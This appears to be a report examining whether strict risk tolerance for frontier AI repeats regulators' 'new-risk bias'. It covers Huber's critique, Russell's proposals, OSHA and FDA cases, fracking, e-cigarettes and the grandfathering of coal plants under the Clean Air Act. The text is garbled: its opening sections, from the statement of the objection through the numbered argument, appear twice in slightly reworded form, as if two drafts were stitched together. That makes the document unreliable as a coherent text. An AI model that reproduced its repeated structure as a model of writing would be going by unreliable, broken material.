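# New-risk bias, grandfathering and the case for or against strict risk tolerance for AI

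## The objection and its premises

Governments often hold a new technology to stricter standards than the one it competes with. A company must show that a new pesticide is safe enough before selling it, while most older pesticides stay on sale. A new power station has to meet tighter pollution limits than an old one. Critics of American regulation have argued since the early 1980s that this practice can cause deaths, because it keeps people using older, more dangerous technologies. They object to *new-risk bias*, which means holding a new hazard to a stricter standard than an equally or more dangerous old one only because it is new.

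The same complaint can be made about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some researchers want developers to show that the risk of catastrophe is very low before going ahead with such systems. Nobody required this of cars or coal-fired power stations before they became widespread. The demand on AI may repeat an old mistake, or AI may differ from cars and coal in ways that justify stricter treatment.

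### Risk tolerance, new hazards and new sources

A hazard is a source of potential harm. The size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A *risk tolerance* is the level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead, and it can be a number or a form of words. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give two numerical examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". These are closer than they look, since one counts hours and the other years. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year at the aviation limit runs a risk of about three in a million annually,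 which falls between the two British figures. (The match is rough: one limit covers failures of the aircraft and the other covers deaths.)

A risk tolerance stated in words might require a firm to keep a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". For AI companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends something closer to a numerical tolerance, with a maximum acceptable risk for each type of harm, ideally including a probability and a measure of severity such as lives lost or economic damage.

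A "new" risk can be either a new source of an old hazard or a new hazard. A new coal plant is a *new source*, because it emits the same kinds of pollution as plants that doctors and engineers have studied for generations. The first nuclear plants were a *new hazard*, because a reactor accident could hurt people in a way that no earlier power station could. Ignorance may be a decent reason for caution about a new hazard, but it is a much weaker reason with a new source, since people have already studied the hazard.

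If the rules for new plants are stricter than those for old ones, and therefore more expensive to meet, owners have a reason to keep the old plants running. This effect, called *new-source bias*, can arise even when everyone fully understands the hazard. It is most likely under *grandfathering*, where a rule exempts whatever already exists.

*Strict AI tolerance* is the view that frontier AI may proceed only if its developer, or someone else, has shown that its risk of catastrophe is very low. The computer scientist Stuart Russell holds a clear version of this view. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell would have developers show, before they deploy a product, that the risk of losing control of it is below a fixed threshold. Russell's model is nuclear power, where he says people accept a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. In a statement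 to the US Senate, he also said that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe.

Strict risk tolerance sets a very low limit on risk and requires developers to prove that they are under it. The burden of proof can stop a project even when the true risk is under the limit. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts this. It considers a single joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across most kinds of thinking. At each of a list of checkpoints, the project's technical teams would have to give its board a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe. If they could not, the project would stop there, whether the system was unsafe or nobody yet knew how to make the case. The paper also concedes that watertight safety cases for very advanced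 models may be impossible before training. A critic can object to the limit or to who has to prove that it is met, and the two objections need different answers.

### The argument in steps

The objection to strict AI tolerance runs as follows.

1. Regulation holds new risks to stricter standards than old ones.
2. Where the new would replace the old, this raises total harm.
3. Newness by itself does not justify the difference.
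4. A strict AI tolerance is a case of the same pattern.

So regulators should relax it.

Huber (1983) made the first three claims about American health and safety law in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*. The fourth claim extends them to AI.

The objection depends mostly on premise 2, whose opening clause matters because a product that adds a danger differs from one that displaces a larger danger. Huber thought that most new products "substitute for" old risks and do not "add to" them. *Redistributing Risk*, a 1985 article in the magazine *Regulation*, applies the point to electricity: when a new coal or nuclear plant starts up, it displaces both the power and the risk of an older one. If the new plant is kept out, the older one keeps running.

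Even when the new thing is a substitute for the old, a strict rule does not always increase total harm. Suppose a town has 100 old boilers, each causing 10 units of harm a year, and a new model causes 4. Without a strict rule, 50 owners would switch, and total harm would be 50 × 4 plus 50 × 10, or 700. A strict rule cuts the harm from each new boiler to 2 but raises its price. If only 20 owners then switch, total harm rises to 840. If 45 switch, it falls to 640. The rule increases total harm if fewer than 38 owners switch. Premise 2 is therefore an empirical claim about three quantities: how dangerous the old thing is, how much safer the rule makes the new one, and how far the rule slows replacement. Measuring only the first is not enough to show that the rule does harm.

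Replacing an old hazard with something new can increase risk. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, points out that bans on asbestos may lead companies to use more dangerous substitutes. In that case, the problem comes from regulating an old hazard strictly and its replacement laxly, the reverse of what Huber feared.

I think premise 4 is the most demanding of the four, although it looks like a modest claim about how to classify AI.

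## The objection and its premises

Governments often ask more of a new technology than of the one it competes with. A company has to show that a new pesticide is safe enough before selling it, while older pesticides mostly stay on sale. A new power station has to meet tighter pollution limits than an old one. Critics of American regultion have argued since the early 1980s that this practice can lead to deaths because it keeps older, more dangerous technologies in use. They object to *new-risk bias*, which means holding a new hazard to a stricter standard than an old one of equal or greater danger, with no reason beyond its newness.

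The complaint is easy to extend to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some researchers want developers to proceed with these systems only after showing that the risk of catastrophe is very low. Cars and coal-fired power stations didn't have to meet that standard before they became widespread. The demand on AI may be another case of new-risk bias, or AI may differ from cars and coal in ways that justify stricter treatment.

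### Risk tolerance, new hazards and new sources

A hazard is a source of potential harm. The size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A *risk tolerance* is the level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead, and it can be a number or a form of words. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give two numerical examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". These are closer than they look, since one counts hours and the other years. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year at the aviation limit runs a risk of about three in a million annually,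 which falls between the two British figures. (The match is rough: one limit covers failures of the aircraft and the other covers deaths.)

A risk tolerance stated in words might require a firm to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". For AI companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends a more numerical tolerance that sets a maximum acceptable risk for each type of harm, ideally with a probability and a measure of severity such as lives lost or economic damage.

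The word "new" covers two situations that should be treated separately. A new coal plant is a *new source* of an old hazard, because it gives off the same kinds of pollution that doctors and engineers have studied for generations. The first nuclear plants were a *new hazard*, because a reactor accident could hurt people in a way that no earlier power station could. Ignorance may be a decent reason for caution about a new hazard, but it is a much weaker reason for caution about a new source, since the hazard has already been studied.

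If the rules for new plants are stricter, and therefore more expensive to meet, owners have a reason to keep old plants running. This effect is called *new-source bias*, and it can arise even when everyone fully understands the hazard. The extreme case is *grandfathering*, where a rule exempts whatever already exists and applies only to what comes later.

*Strict AI tolerance* is the view that frontier AI may proceed only if someone has shown that its risk of catastrophe is very low. The computer scientist Stuart Russell holds a clear version of it. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants developers to show, before they deploy a product, that the risk of losing control of it is below a fixed threshold. His model is nuclear power, where, according to Koch, people accept a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. In a statement to the US Senate,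 Russell also said that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe.

Strict risk tolerance for AI sets a very low limit on risk and requires developers to prove that they meet it. This burden of proof can stop a project even when the true risk is under the limit. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) openly accepts this. It considers a single central project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across most kinds of thinking. At each of a list of checkpoints, the project's technical teams would have to give its board a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe. If they could not, the project would stop there, whether the system was unsafe or nobody yet knew how to make the case. The paper also concedes that watertight safety cases for very advanced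 models may be impossible before training. A critic can therefore object to the limit or to the burden of proof, and the two objections need different answers.

### The argument in steps

The objection to strict AI tolerance runs as follows.

1. Regulation holds new risks to stricter standards than old ones.
2. Where the new would replace the old, this raises total harm.
3. Newness by itself does not justify the difference.
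4. A strict AI tolerance is a case of the same pattern.

So regulators should relax it.

Huber made the first three claims about American health and safety law in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983). The fourth extends them to AI.

The objection depends mostly on premise 2, and the premise's opening clause matters because a product that adds a danger to the world differs from one that displaces a larger danger. Huber thought that most new products replace old risks. *Redistributing Risk* (1985), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, applies the point to electricity. When a new coal or nuclear plant starts up, it displaces both the power and the risk of an older one. If the new plant is blocked, the older one keeps running.

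Even among substitutes, a strict rule does not always increase total harm. Suppose a town has 100 old boilers, each causing 10 units of harm a year, and a new model causes 4. Without a new rule, 50 owners would switch, and total harm would be 50 × 4 plus 50 × 10, or 700. Now suppose the town passes a strict rule that cuts the harm from each new boiler to 2 but makes it more expensive. Total harm rises to 840 if only 20 owners switch, but falls to 640 if 45 do. The rule increases total harm if fewer than 38 switch. Premise 2 is therefore an empirical claim. Its truth depends on how much the rule slows replacement, how much safer it makes the new product and how dangerous the old one is, so measuring the old danger alone does not show that the rule does harm.

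A newer product is not always safer than the one it replaces. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, points out that bans on asbestos may lead companies to use more dangerous substitutes. In that case the added danger comes from strictness about an old hazard, whereas Huber feared the effects of strictness about new ones.

Premise 4 places AI in an existing category, which requires three claims to be true. Frontier AI must face a stricter standard than some older hazard that is at least as dangerous, it must replace that hazard (otherwise premise 2 does not apply), and nothing except its newness can explain the stricter treatment. A defender of strict tolerance needs to refute only one of these claims, and a critic who shows only that governments regulated coal plants badly has not established any of them.

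This report tests premises 1 and 2 in the next section and in the histories of coal plants, nuclear power, and food additives, chemicals and drugs. It tests premise 3 in the sections on unknown probabilities, irreversible harm and short safety records. The comparison of AI with older hazards and the discussion of whether AI's hazards are new in kind are relevant to premise 4. The sections on established firms and on exemptions for existing models return to premise 2 within the AI industry.

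### What an inconsistency proves

The objection is a consistency argument. Someone who makes this kind of argument claims that two cases are alike in every relevant respect but that people treat them differently. If the cases are alike in this way, at least one of the treatments is wrong, but the comparison alone does not show which.

Huber gives the example of soft-drink bottles. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned bottles made of acrylonitrile, a plastic, because small amounts of the carcinogenic material leached into the drink. Glass bottles stayed legal, although the pressure of a fizzy drink can make a flawed one explode. Huber reports that exploding bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year, and that the law never let the FDA compare the two dangers.

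Someone who finds this inconsistent can *level down* by relaxing the stricter rule and allowing the plastic bottle, since people already put up with something as bad. Or they can *level up* by tightening the laxer rule, perhaps by making bottlers use thicker glass. The third reply is to *justify the difference* on the grounds that a burst bottle injures someone at once, in plain view, and the victim knows whom to sue, while a cancer may appear decades later and nobody can trace it to a drink.

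Huber's figures do not show which of these replies is right. He counts the injuries from glass but does not estimate the cancers from plastic, so his story shows that the FDA never compared the two risks, but not which was greater. As he notes, plastic bottles did replace glass ones, so this ban can have prolonged the use of glass only until another plastic arrived.

The reply about cancer also doesn't depend on the hazard being new. Delay and untraceable victims would be just as good a reason for strictness about a carcinogen that people had used for centuries. A simple test for premise 3 is whether a reason for treating a new hazard strictly would still apply if the hazard were old. If it would, the reason may well be sound, but it supports strictness towards old hazards too. Only a reason that weakens as a hazard ages can justify a standard that depends on age.

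The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that comparisons of size should settle such questions. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) rejects both applying the same standard for reducing risk to every sector and weighing total risks against total benefits. He describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh its health risks, although the neighbours bear all of those risks and get a small share of the money. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* makes the related point that two risks of the same size can differ in acceptability, because it matters whether people endanger themselves or somebody else to earn a fortune. This challenges premise 2, which counts total harm regardless of who suffers it.

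Huber's answer to such arguments was that an agency with finite resources will end up paralysed if it has to treat every risk as special, and that under American law paralysis keeps old risks in place and new ones out. That is a fair warning about how agencies work, but it does not show that consent and fairness are irrelevant. A legislature could take account of them without asking an agency to treat each hazard as unique.

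European transport has an established form of levelling down. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a rule called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Huber similarly wanted to use old risks as the benchmark for new ones. Such a benchmark carries over any faults in the old standard, so if the old hazard is far too dangerous, a new one that matches it will be too.

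Consistency can also support much stricter limits. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* compares physicists' estimates of the chance that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the world with British limits for nuclear waste. Those limits rule out a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people, which is five millionths of an expected death per year. For a world population of about six billion, the same expected loss allows an annual chance of global catastrophe of roughly one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The paper argues that the acceptable chance should be far lower still, since a consistent policy would treat the death of everyone as worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly scales up from the accident rate of airlines to set a limit for AI.

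So the conclusion depends on what AI is compared with. Consistency with the standard for an old coal plant seems to favour relaxing the rule for AI, while a comparison with a nuclear waste store favours a limit so low that it is hard to see how anyone could show that AI meets it. Either way, the arguer needs an independent reason to think that the standard chosen for comparison is itself set correctly.

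Premise 2 doesn't establish that the new rule should be relaxed. It says that strictness about the new does damage, but that damage comes from the gap between the two rules, which tightening the old rule would also close. In the town with the boilers, a tax on old boilers would speed up replacement without relaxing any rule. Relaxing the new rule is the better remedy only where tightening the old one is impossible or too burdensome.

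### Two neighbouring objections

People often conflate this objection with the claim that the risk from AI is small. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects the idea that it is a potential superintelligence. Anyone who agrees has grounds to doubt the worst catastrophes. But that dispute is about what AI can do, and settling it doesn't require comparing AI with coal or glass bottles. The new-risk objection could hold even if AI were quite dangerous, as long as regulators tolerated something worse that AI would replace. And even if the risk were small, a strict tolerance would still bind developers, because they would have to prove that it was small.

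The new-risk objection compares one danger with another, so it differs from the claim that AI's benefits, such as wealth, knowledge or convenience, outweigh its risks. Some supporters of risk tolerances also consider benefits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that a society must accept some trade-off between risk and benefit before it can answer the question "How safe is safe enough?", and finds that discussion of this trade-off is largely absent from efforts to govern AI.

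In medicine, the line between providing a benefit and reducing an old risk is blurred. If an AI system designs a cure for a deadly disease, the cure does both. The lives it saves support the new-risk objection only if the cure depends on the kind of system that the strict tolerance would hold back. If a smaller and safer model could have found the same cure, the tolerance has not prolonged the old risk.

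## Why regulation treats new risks more strictly than old ones

Peter Huber was a law clerk at the US Supreme Court, with a doctorate in mechanical engineering, when he published two papers on American risk law in 1983. "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation", in the *Virginia Law Review*, examined the statutes. "Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation" made the argument for a wider readership. An early admirer was Antonin Scalia, later a Supreme Court justice, who was then helping to edit the magazine *Regulation*. In City Journal's *Peter Huber the Visionary*, a colleague recalls that Scalia responded to an unsolicited essay by Huber on the government's "double standard" by saying the magazine must run the article, meet the author and hire him.

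Huber distinguishes two kinds of law. Congress passes one kind when it decides that an existing activity, such as coal mining, is too dangerous, and the other to keep out a danger that has not yet arrived. Agencies implement the first through *standard setting*, where people may continue as before until the agency writes a rule, and the agency must show that the risk warrants it. They implement the second through *screening*, where nobody may sell the product or start the activity without permission, and the applicant must show that it is safe.

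### Screening and standard setting compared

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace standards, while the FDA screens food additives and drugs. The two agencies deal with chemically similar poisons. Suppose a toxic chemical is found in the air of a factory that has used it for forty years, and a similar chemical appears in a company's application to sell a new food additive.

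The factory can carry on as before until OSHA notices the hazard, gathers evidence and writes a rule, and a court will throw the rule out if the evidence is thin. The company with the additive needs the FDA's approval before it sells anything. If the evidence is thin, the FDA can refuse, and a court will uphold the refusal even if the agency admits that it knows nothing about the danger. Huber points out that there is often a wide gap between what an applicant can show to be acceptably safe and what an agency can show to be unacceptably dangerous. The law allows old products that fall in this gap but not new ones.

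The applicant also pays for the tests. In one of Huber's examples, a pesticide needs $20 million of testing before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will license it. A manufacturer that expects to make only $19 million from the pesticide will never apply, even if it is completely safe. Licensing therefore favours big products. Approval for one 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant costs less than approval for two 500-megawatt plants, and a pesticide that kills many species can earn back its testing costs more easily than one that kills a single pest. Standard setting tends to be harder on big products, because an agency does the most good by regulating the largest sources, and it may never regulate a small firm with an unusual hazard.

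Delay also hurts the applicant, because the company earns nothing from the product and its patent runs down while the FDA considers the application. A factory benefits from delay because it saves the cost of complying while OSHA considers a rule, so its owners have a good reason to use lawyers to prolong the process.

Huber sees the treatment of cost as the most important difference between standard setting and screening. Laws on standard setting nearly always limit what an agency can make an industry spend, but laws on screening rarely do. Some screening agencies must weigh costs against benefits, but the applicant usually has to prove the benefits, so doubts about either count against the new product.

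In 1983, the choice of procedure followed the age of the hazard fairly closely. Federal agencies set standards for coal and screened reactors, and the rules for pesticides were split in the same way. Huber admits that some laws, such as the Clean Air Act, mixed the two procedures. Another of his examples, that the government set standards for cars but screened aircraft, fits less well. Airlines had been carrying passengers for more than half a century by then, so newness cannot explain why the government still screened aircraft.

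### The benzene and cotton-dust cases

Two Supreme Court decisions show how much the procedure matters. OSHA had found it slow and difficult to write a separate standard for each workplace carcinogen, so it proposed a general policy. The policy would bar employers from bringing a chemical into a workplace if it caused cancer in test animals, unless they could prove that some level of exposure was safe. OSHA would not have to estimate the risk to people. Just before it issued the official policy, OSHA issued a standard for benzene, a carcinogenic industrial chemical, based on much the same reasoning.

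According to Huber, the Supreme Court held in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) that OSHA had to show that its standard would reduce a "significant risk", and that employers did not have to show that their workplaces were safe. A screening agency never has to show that it would reduce a significant risk.

In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), textile companies challenged OSHA's new limit on cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis. They argued that the limit was invalid because OSHA had not based it on a cost-benefit analysis. The Court sided with OSHA because the statute required only that a standard be "feasible". But Huber points out that the Court took "feasible" to mean that the expense must not threaten the industry as a whole. By OSHA's own estimate, 15 percent of textile workers would continue to suffer from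 byssinosis under the new limit, and anything stricter would have cost the industry too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, did not have to consider economic effects when it withheld a licence from the Diablo Canyon plant in California.

Both cases concern old hazards, so they are better evidence of leniency towards old risks than of harshness towards new ones. In the benzene case, OSHA tried to close the gap by regulating familiar carcinogens roughly as strictly as the FDA regulates new additives. The Court held that OSHA's statute did not allow this, but Congress could have changed the statute. The claim that relaxing the rules for new products is the only practical way to close the gap is therefore a guess about politics. Huber more or less made that guess, since he took the reluctance to regulate old risks as given and built his remedy around it.

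### Why legislators keep new risks out

One explanation for the double standard is that people understand familiar hazards better, so these can safely stay in use while an agency works out a rule. Huber is sceptical, because information was poor even about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. He also doubts that the fear of rare catastrophes explains much, since old technologies such as dams can cause catastrophes too. He is more persuaded by Robert Crandall's suggestion that the double standard came from regional politics. On this view, the older industrial states of the Frost Belt had more political power than the newer ones of the Sun Belt, and strict rules for new industry suited the older states.

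Huber's own explanation is that Congress overlooks the benefits lost when products never reach the market. Cleaning up an old hazard visibly costs money. Firms have to refit their factories, consumers may lose products they are used to, and both complain. Keeping a new product out seems harmless because the people who miss its benefits mostly don't know it. Huber mentions patients who waited years for drugs that other countries had already approved. Even the manufacturers may not complain much, because they stay out of the field if the rules are strict and predictable.

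This account persuasively explains why a legislature would get the balance wrong, but it applies mainly to products that nobody has bought yet. People will defend a product that already has customers. Congress, for example, passed a special act to keep saccharin on sale.

Huber also thought that early regulation makes mistakes more likely. Courts used to deal with hazards after the fact, by making whoever caused an injury pay for it. By then people knew what the product was good for and whom it had hurt, but someone who decides in advance may know neither. A century earlier, campaigners had tried to ban vaccination, and probably no one in that debate gave much weight to the eventual eradication of smallpox. Strict rules can also lead the public to demand stricter ones, if people take them as a sign of danger.

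Waiting for the injuries also has drawbacks. Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, point out that many modern hazards cause harm slowly and spread it thinly across many people, so victims cannot easily tell who is responsible and often never sue. Firms also worry little about such distant harms. In one of their calculations, a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million in twenty years is equivalent to losing about $150,000 today at an interest rate of 10 percent, so a firm that cared only about profit would spend no more than that to prevent it.

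### Comparing a new product with what it replaces

Because Huber thought most new products are substitutes for existing ones, he wanted one agency to regulate all the products that do the same job, by roughly the same criteria. An Electric Power Safety Administration, for example, would cover both coal and nuclear power. In 1983 the NRC put nearly all its effort into estimating the risks of reactors, the EPA spent far less on estimating those of coal, and neither was encouraged to compare the two. One of them could have been tightening its rules on the safer source and thereby pushing production towards the more dangerous one.

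He preferred this to a general weighing of costs and benefits, which would give applicants one more thing to prove. He also thought comparing two risks was much easier than showing that something is safe in absolute terms. Smaller reforms were already under way, such as a bill to stop patents from running down during regulatory review and a law to subsidise the licensing of drugs for very rare diseases. These would make screening cheaper without changing who bears the burden of proof.

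Comparing new risks with old ones has its own difficulties. Somebody has to decide what a new product would replace, which may not be clear before it goes on sale. The agency also has to estimate the new risk well enough to compare it with the old one. Huber replies that you cannot rationally control what you cannot measure, so there is no point in regulating unmeasurable risks. That may be fair for risks that nobody could ever measure. But with most new hazards, nobody has measured the risk yet, and an agency might reasonably want to find out more first.

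The good record of new products is also a weaker argument for relaxing the rules if the rules helped produce it. New power plants are safer partly because of the stricter standards, as well as the more remote sites that Regulation mentions, so relaxing the standards would remove some of the advantage.

### Evidence that people penalise novelty

Statutes show which procedure applies to a product, but not whether people judge it more harshly because it is new. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied this more directly by asking experts and members of the public to rank activities and technologies by riskiness. According to Gillette and Krier, who review the studies, the experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year, but the public's did not. Mistaken beliefs about the number of deaths didn't fully explain the difference, because the public's own estimates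 of annual deaths agreed only loosely with their rankings. Unfamiliarity also affected how they ranked risks, as did severity, the potential for catastrophe and whether people had chosen to run the risk.

This makes it hard to say how much newness matters by itself. The public ranked nuclear power as riskier than the experts did. Nuclear power was unfamiliar, but a reactor could also cause a catastrophe among people who had never agreed to live with one, and those features would probably still alarm people after a century of use. When asked to consider such features, the experts made judgements very close to the public's, but they left the features out when they went back to ranking risks. The two groups seem to have disagreed mostly about what the word "risk" covers.

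The economist Viscusi asked a sample of American state judges a narrower question. They had to advise a pharmaceutical company on which of two drugs to market for CAT scans. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but the true risk could be zero or as high as one in 50,000. Over three million scans, the old drug would kill about 30 people and the new one about 20, or 60 at worst. Even so, 57 percent of the judges chose the old drug. They explained that a company gets less blame for a well-known hazard than for a new one. This is a prediction about how other people assign blame, and a judge could make it while thinking that the new drug was better.

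Viscusi and Michael Moore also found that liability costs take up a larger share of sales in industries with rapid technological change. Viscusi considers this consistent with courts disliking new technology, but the same pattern would appear if new products injure more people while their makers are still learning. Low levels of liability were associated with more spending on research, and only very high levels with less. These findings are about courts, which mostly act after an injury, so they are weak evidence of how agencies treat a product beforehand.

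The best example involving agencies comes from *Lessons for New Technologies* (Marchant 2008), which argues openly for lighter regulation. Plant breeders can make a crop resistant to herbicides through genetic engineering, or by the older method of causing mutations with chemicals or radiation and keeping the useful ones. The two methods can produce an equivalent trait, and genetic engineering makes more precise changes. Yet the United States and the European Union both regulated the engineered crop strictly but not the other one. The US National Research Council had concluded in 2002 that genetic engineering brought no new categories of risk compared with conventional methods. The difference is hard to explain except by the newness of the method and the public's reaction to it.

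Marchant's other examples are weaker. American law required a label on irradiated food, which put some customers off, but they could still buy the food. He mainly criticizes campaigners' demands in the case of nanotechnology, which works with materials at a very small scale. He also notes that hundreds of nanotechnology products were already on sale and that few governments had passed binding rules on them, which does not look like strict treatment.

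### New hazards that agencies leave alone

Other new technologies followed the same pattern as nanotechnology. In *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), Wansley asked why federal agencies had not regulated fracking, e-cigarettes or driverless cars. He argues that an agency needs a lot of information to make a rule, because it has to publish a proposal, reply to objections, estimate the costs and benefits, and then defend its decision in court. With a new technology this information does not exist yet, so the agency waits. Meanwhile the industry grows and hires lobbyists, and the public gets used to the product. By the time the agency knows enough to act, it may no longer have the political support.

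Fracking is Wansley's most detailed example. Drillers use pressurised liquid to break up underground rock and release oil and gas, and when the practice spread in the 2000s, people worried that chemicals would get into groundwater. In 2005 Congress exempted fracking from permits under the main drinking-water law, unless the drillers used diesel fuel. A draft EPA report in 2011 linked fracking to contamination near Pavillion, Wyoming. After intense criticism, the agency handed the investigation to the state, and the company that had drilled there paid for part of the research. According to the state's final report, fracking fluid was unlikely to have reached the wells.

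In 2015 the Department of the Interior tried to make companies disclose the fracking chemicals they used on federal and tribal land. A judge blocked the rule while the case went on, stressing that there was no confirmed case of fracking contaminating groundwater. Similar reasoning defeated OSHA over benzene, except that here the hazard was new. The companies' spending on lobbying had risen from $29 million in 2001 to $110 million in 2010. The lax treatment may still have done some good, since natural gas often replaced coal and releases about half as much carbon dioxide for the same energy.

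E-cigarettes fit both patterns, because the FDA first left them unregulated and then proposed to treat them more strictly than conventional cigarettes. Wansley reports that the share of American high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 13.4 percent in 2014, while the FDA had yet to regulate them. In April 2014 the agency proposed to bring them under a tobacco law that requires advance review of any product not on sale in the United States by 15 February 2007. An e-cigarette introduced after that date would need a review that long-established cigarettes could skip, although smoking kills more than 480,000 Americans a year.

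E-cigarettes are also a hard case for Huber's remedy. They replace something probably much more dangerous when a smoker switches completely, but they replace nothing when a teenager who would never have smoked takes them up. A trial in New Zealand gave 657 smokers who wanted to quit either e-cigarettes, nicotine patches or placebo e-cigarettes. Six months later, 7.3 percent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 5.8 percent of the patch group and 4.1 percent of the placebo group. The researchers could not conclude that e-cigarettes worked better than either alternative.

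Wansley says less about how agencies neglected driverless cars. His main worry about the cars was that one well-publicised crash would turn the public against them.

Wansley proposes letting agencies pause a new technology for a limited time while they run experiments on it. For fracking, the EPA could have used a lottery to assign proposed drilling sites to unrestricted drilling, drilling with safety measures or no drilling. This would treat new technologies more strictly than old ones, but the reason for doing so would weaken as a technology aged, and the pause would end once the agency had its results. He accepts that such experiments might be impossible or unethical where the risk is catastrophic.

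### How general is the pattern?

Gillette and Krier doubt that agencies are biased against new technology. They were replying mainly to a later article, in which Huber argued that courts should defer to expert agencies. Producers are few and well organised, and each has a lot at stake in an agency's decision. The people at risk are scattered and each has little to gain from lobbying, so the agency hears mostly from producers. Gillette and Krier therefore expect agencies to allow too much risk from new and complex technologies. They make an exception for officials who license drugs. These officials have reason to be cautious, because they are easy to blame if they approve a drug with severe side effects, but few people notice the patients who went without a drug they refused. Even here, Gillette and Krier expect pressure from producers to weaken the caution over time.

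Their argument works better for standard setting than for screening. A well-organised industry can often stop an agency from writing a rule and carry on as before, but a company that needs a licence can't go ahead until the agency acts. This is why their exception concerns a screening agency. Their explanation for it is close to Huber's point about benefits that nobody sees.

Premise 1 is too broad. New products face a stricter standard where a law already requires permission for that kind of product, as with drugs and pesticides. Without such a law, a new product may face hardly any rules for years, because nobody has the evidence an agency would need. Nobody in this debate has counted how often each happens. Huber built his case from statutes that divide the old from the new, and Wansley says he cannot prove his claims in the abstract and can only offer examples. For any particular technology,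 it is more useful to ask whether its maker needs permission, since that determines whether missing evidence counts against the maker or the agency.

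## Grandfathering of coal power plants under the Clean Air Act

Anyone who builds a large coal-fired boiler in the United States needs a permit and expensive equipment to clean the smoke. Boilers that predate the rules could run for decades without either. This is probably the best-measured case of *age-based regulation*, which economists call vintage-differentiated regulation, where the strictness of a rule depends on when the thing it covers was built or sold. It is also a good test of premise 2, that strictness about new things raises total harm, because a new boiler can directly replace an old one.

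### The rules of 1970 and 1977

Coal contains sulphur, and burning it releases sulphur dioxide, a gas that contributes to acid rain and that doctors have linked to asthma and bronchitis. A boiler's owner can cut these emissions by buying lower-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, which removes between 50 and 98 percent of the gas from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites government estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run.

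The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited large boilers whose construction began after 1971 to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Owners could meet this limit by burning low-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress created *New Source Review*, a programme that requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large source of pollution or makes a major change to an existing one. Large new power-plant boilers now also had to remove up to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise have released, so in effect they all needed scrubbers, even if they burned low-sulphur coal.

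Power-plant boilers already under construction by September 1978 were exempt from this requirement. Some still had to meet the 1970 limit or state rules, but the state rules were usually less strict. Getting the permit was also a burden. It took an average of 496 days for new coal boilers between 2002 and 2014, and in counties with polluted air the applicant generally had to pay for emissions cuts elsewhere to offset the emissions from its own boiler.

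Congress expected the exemption to matter for only a generation. People thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker told a hearing that most of the 200 plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. This doesn't prove that the exemption kept them open, since people may have underestimated how long a boiler can last.

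An owner could also try to keep an exempt plant running indefinitely by replacing it piece by piece. To prevent this, the law ends the exemption if the owner makes a "major modification", meaning a physical or operational change that significantly increases the plant's emissions. Routine maintenance doesn't count. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, describe a long dispute over which work is routine. In 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work they had done up to twenty years earlier. The companies said they were stunned, because they had always considered it routine to replace worn parts with more reliable ones.

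Strict enforcement can also deter owners from making worthwhile improvements, because they fear the work will be ruled a major modification. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would make two units more reliable and let them burn less fuel for the same power. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output at its earlier level.

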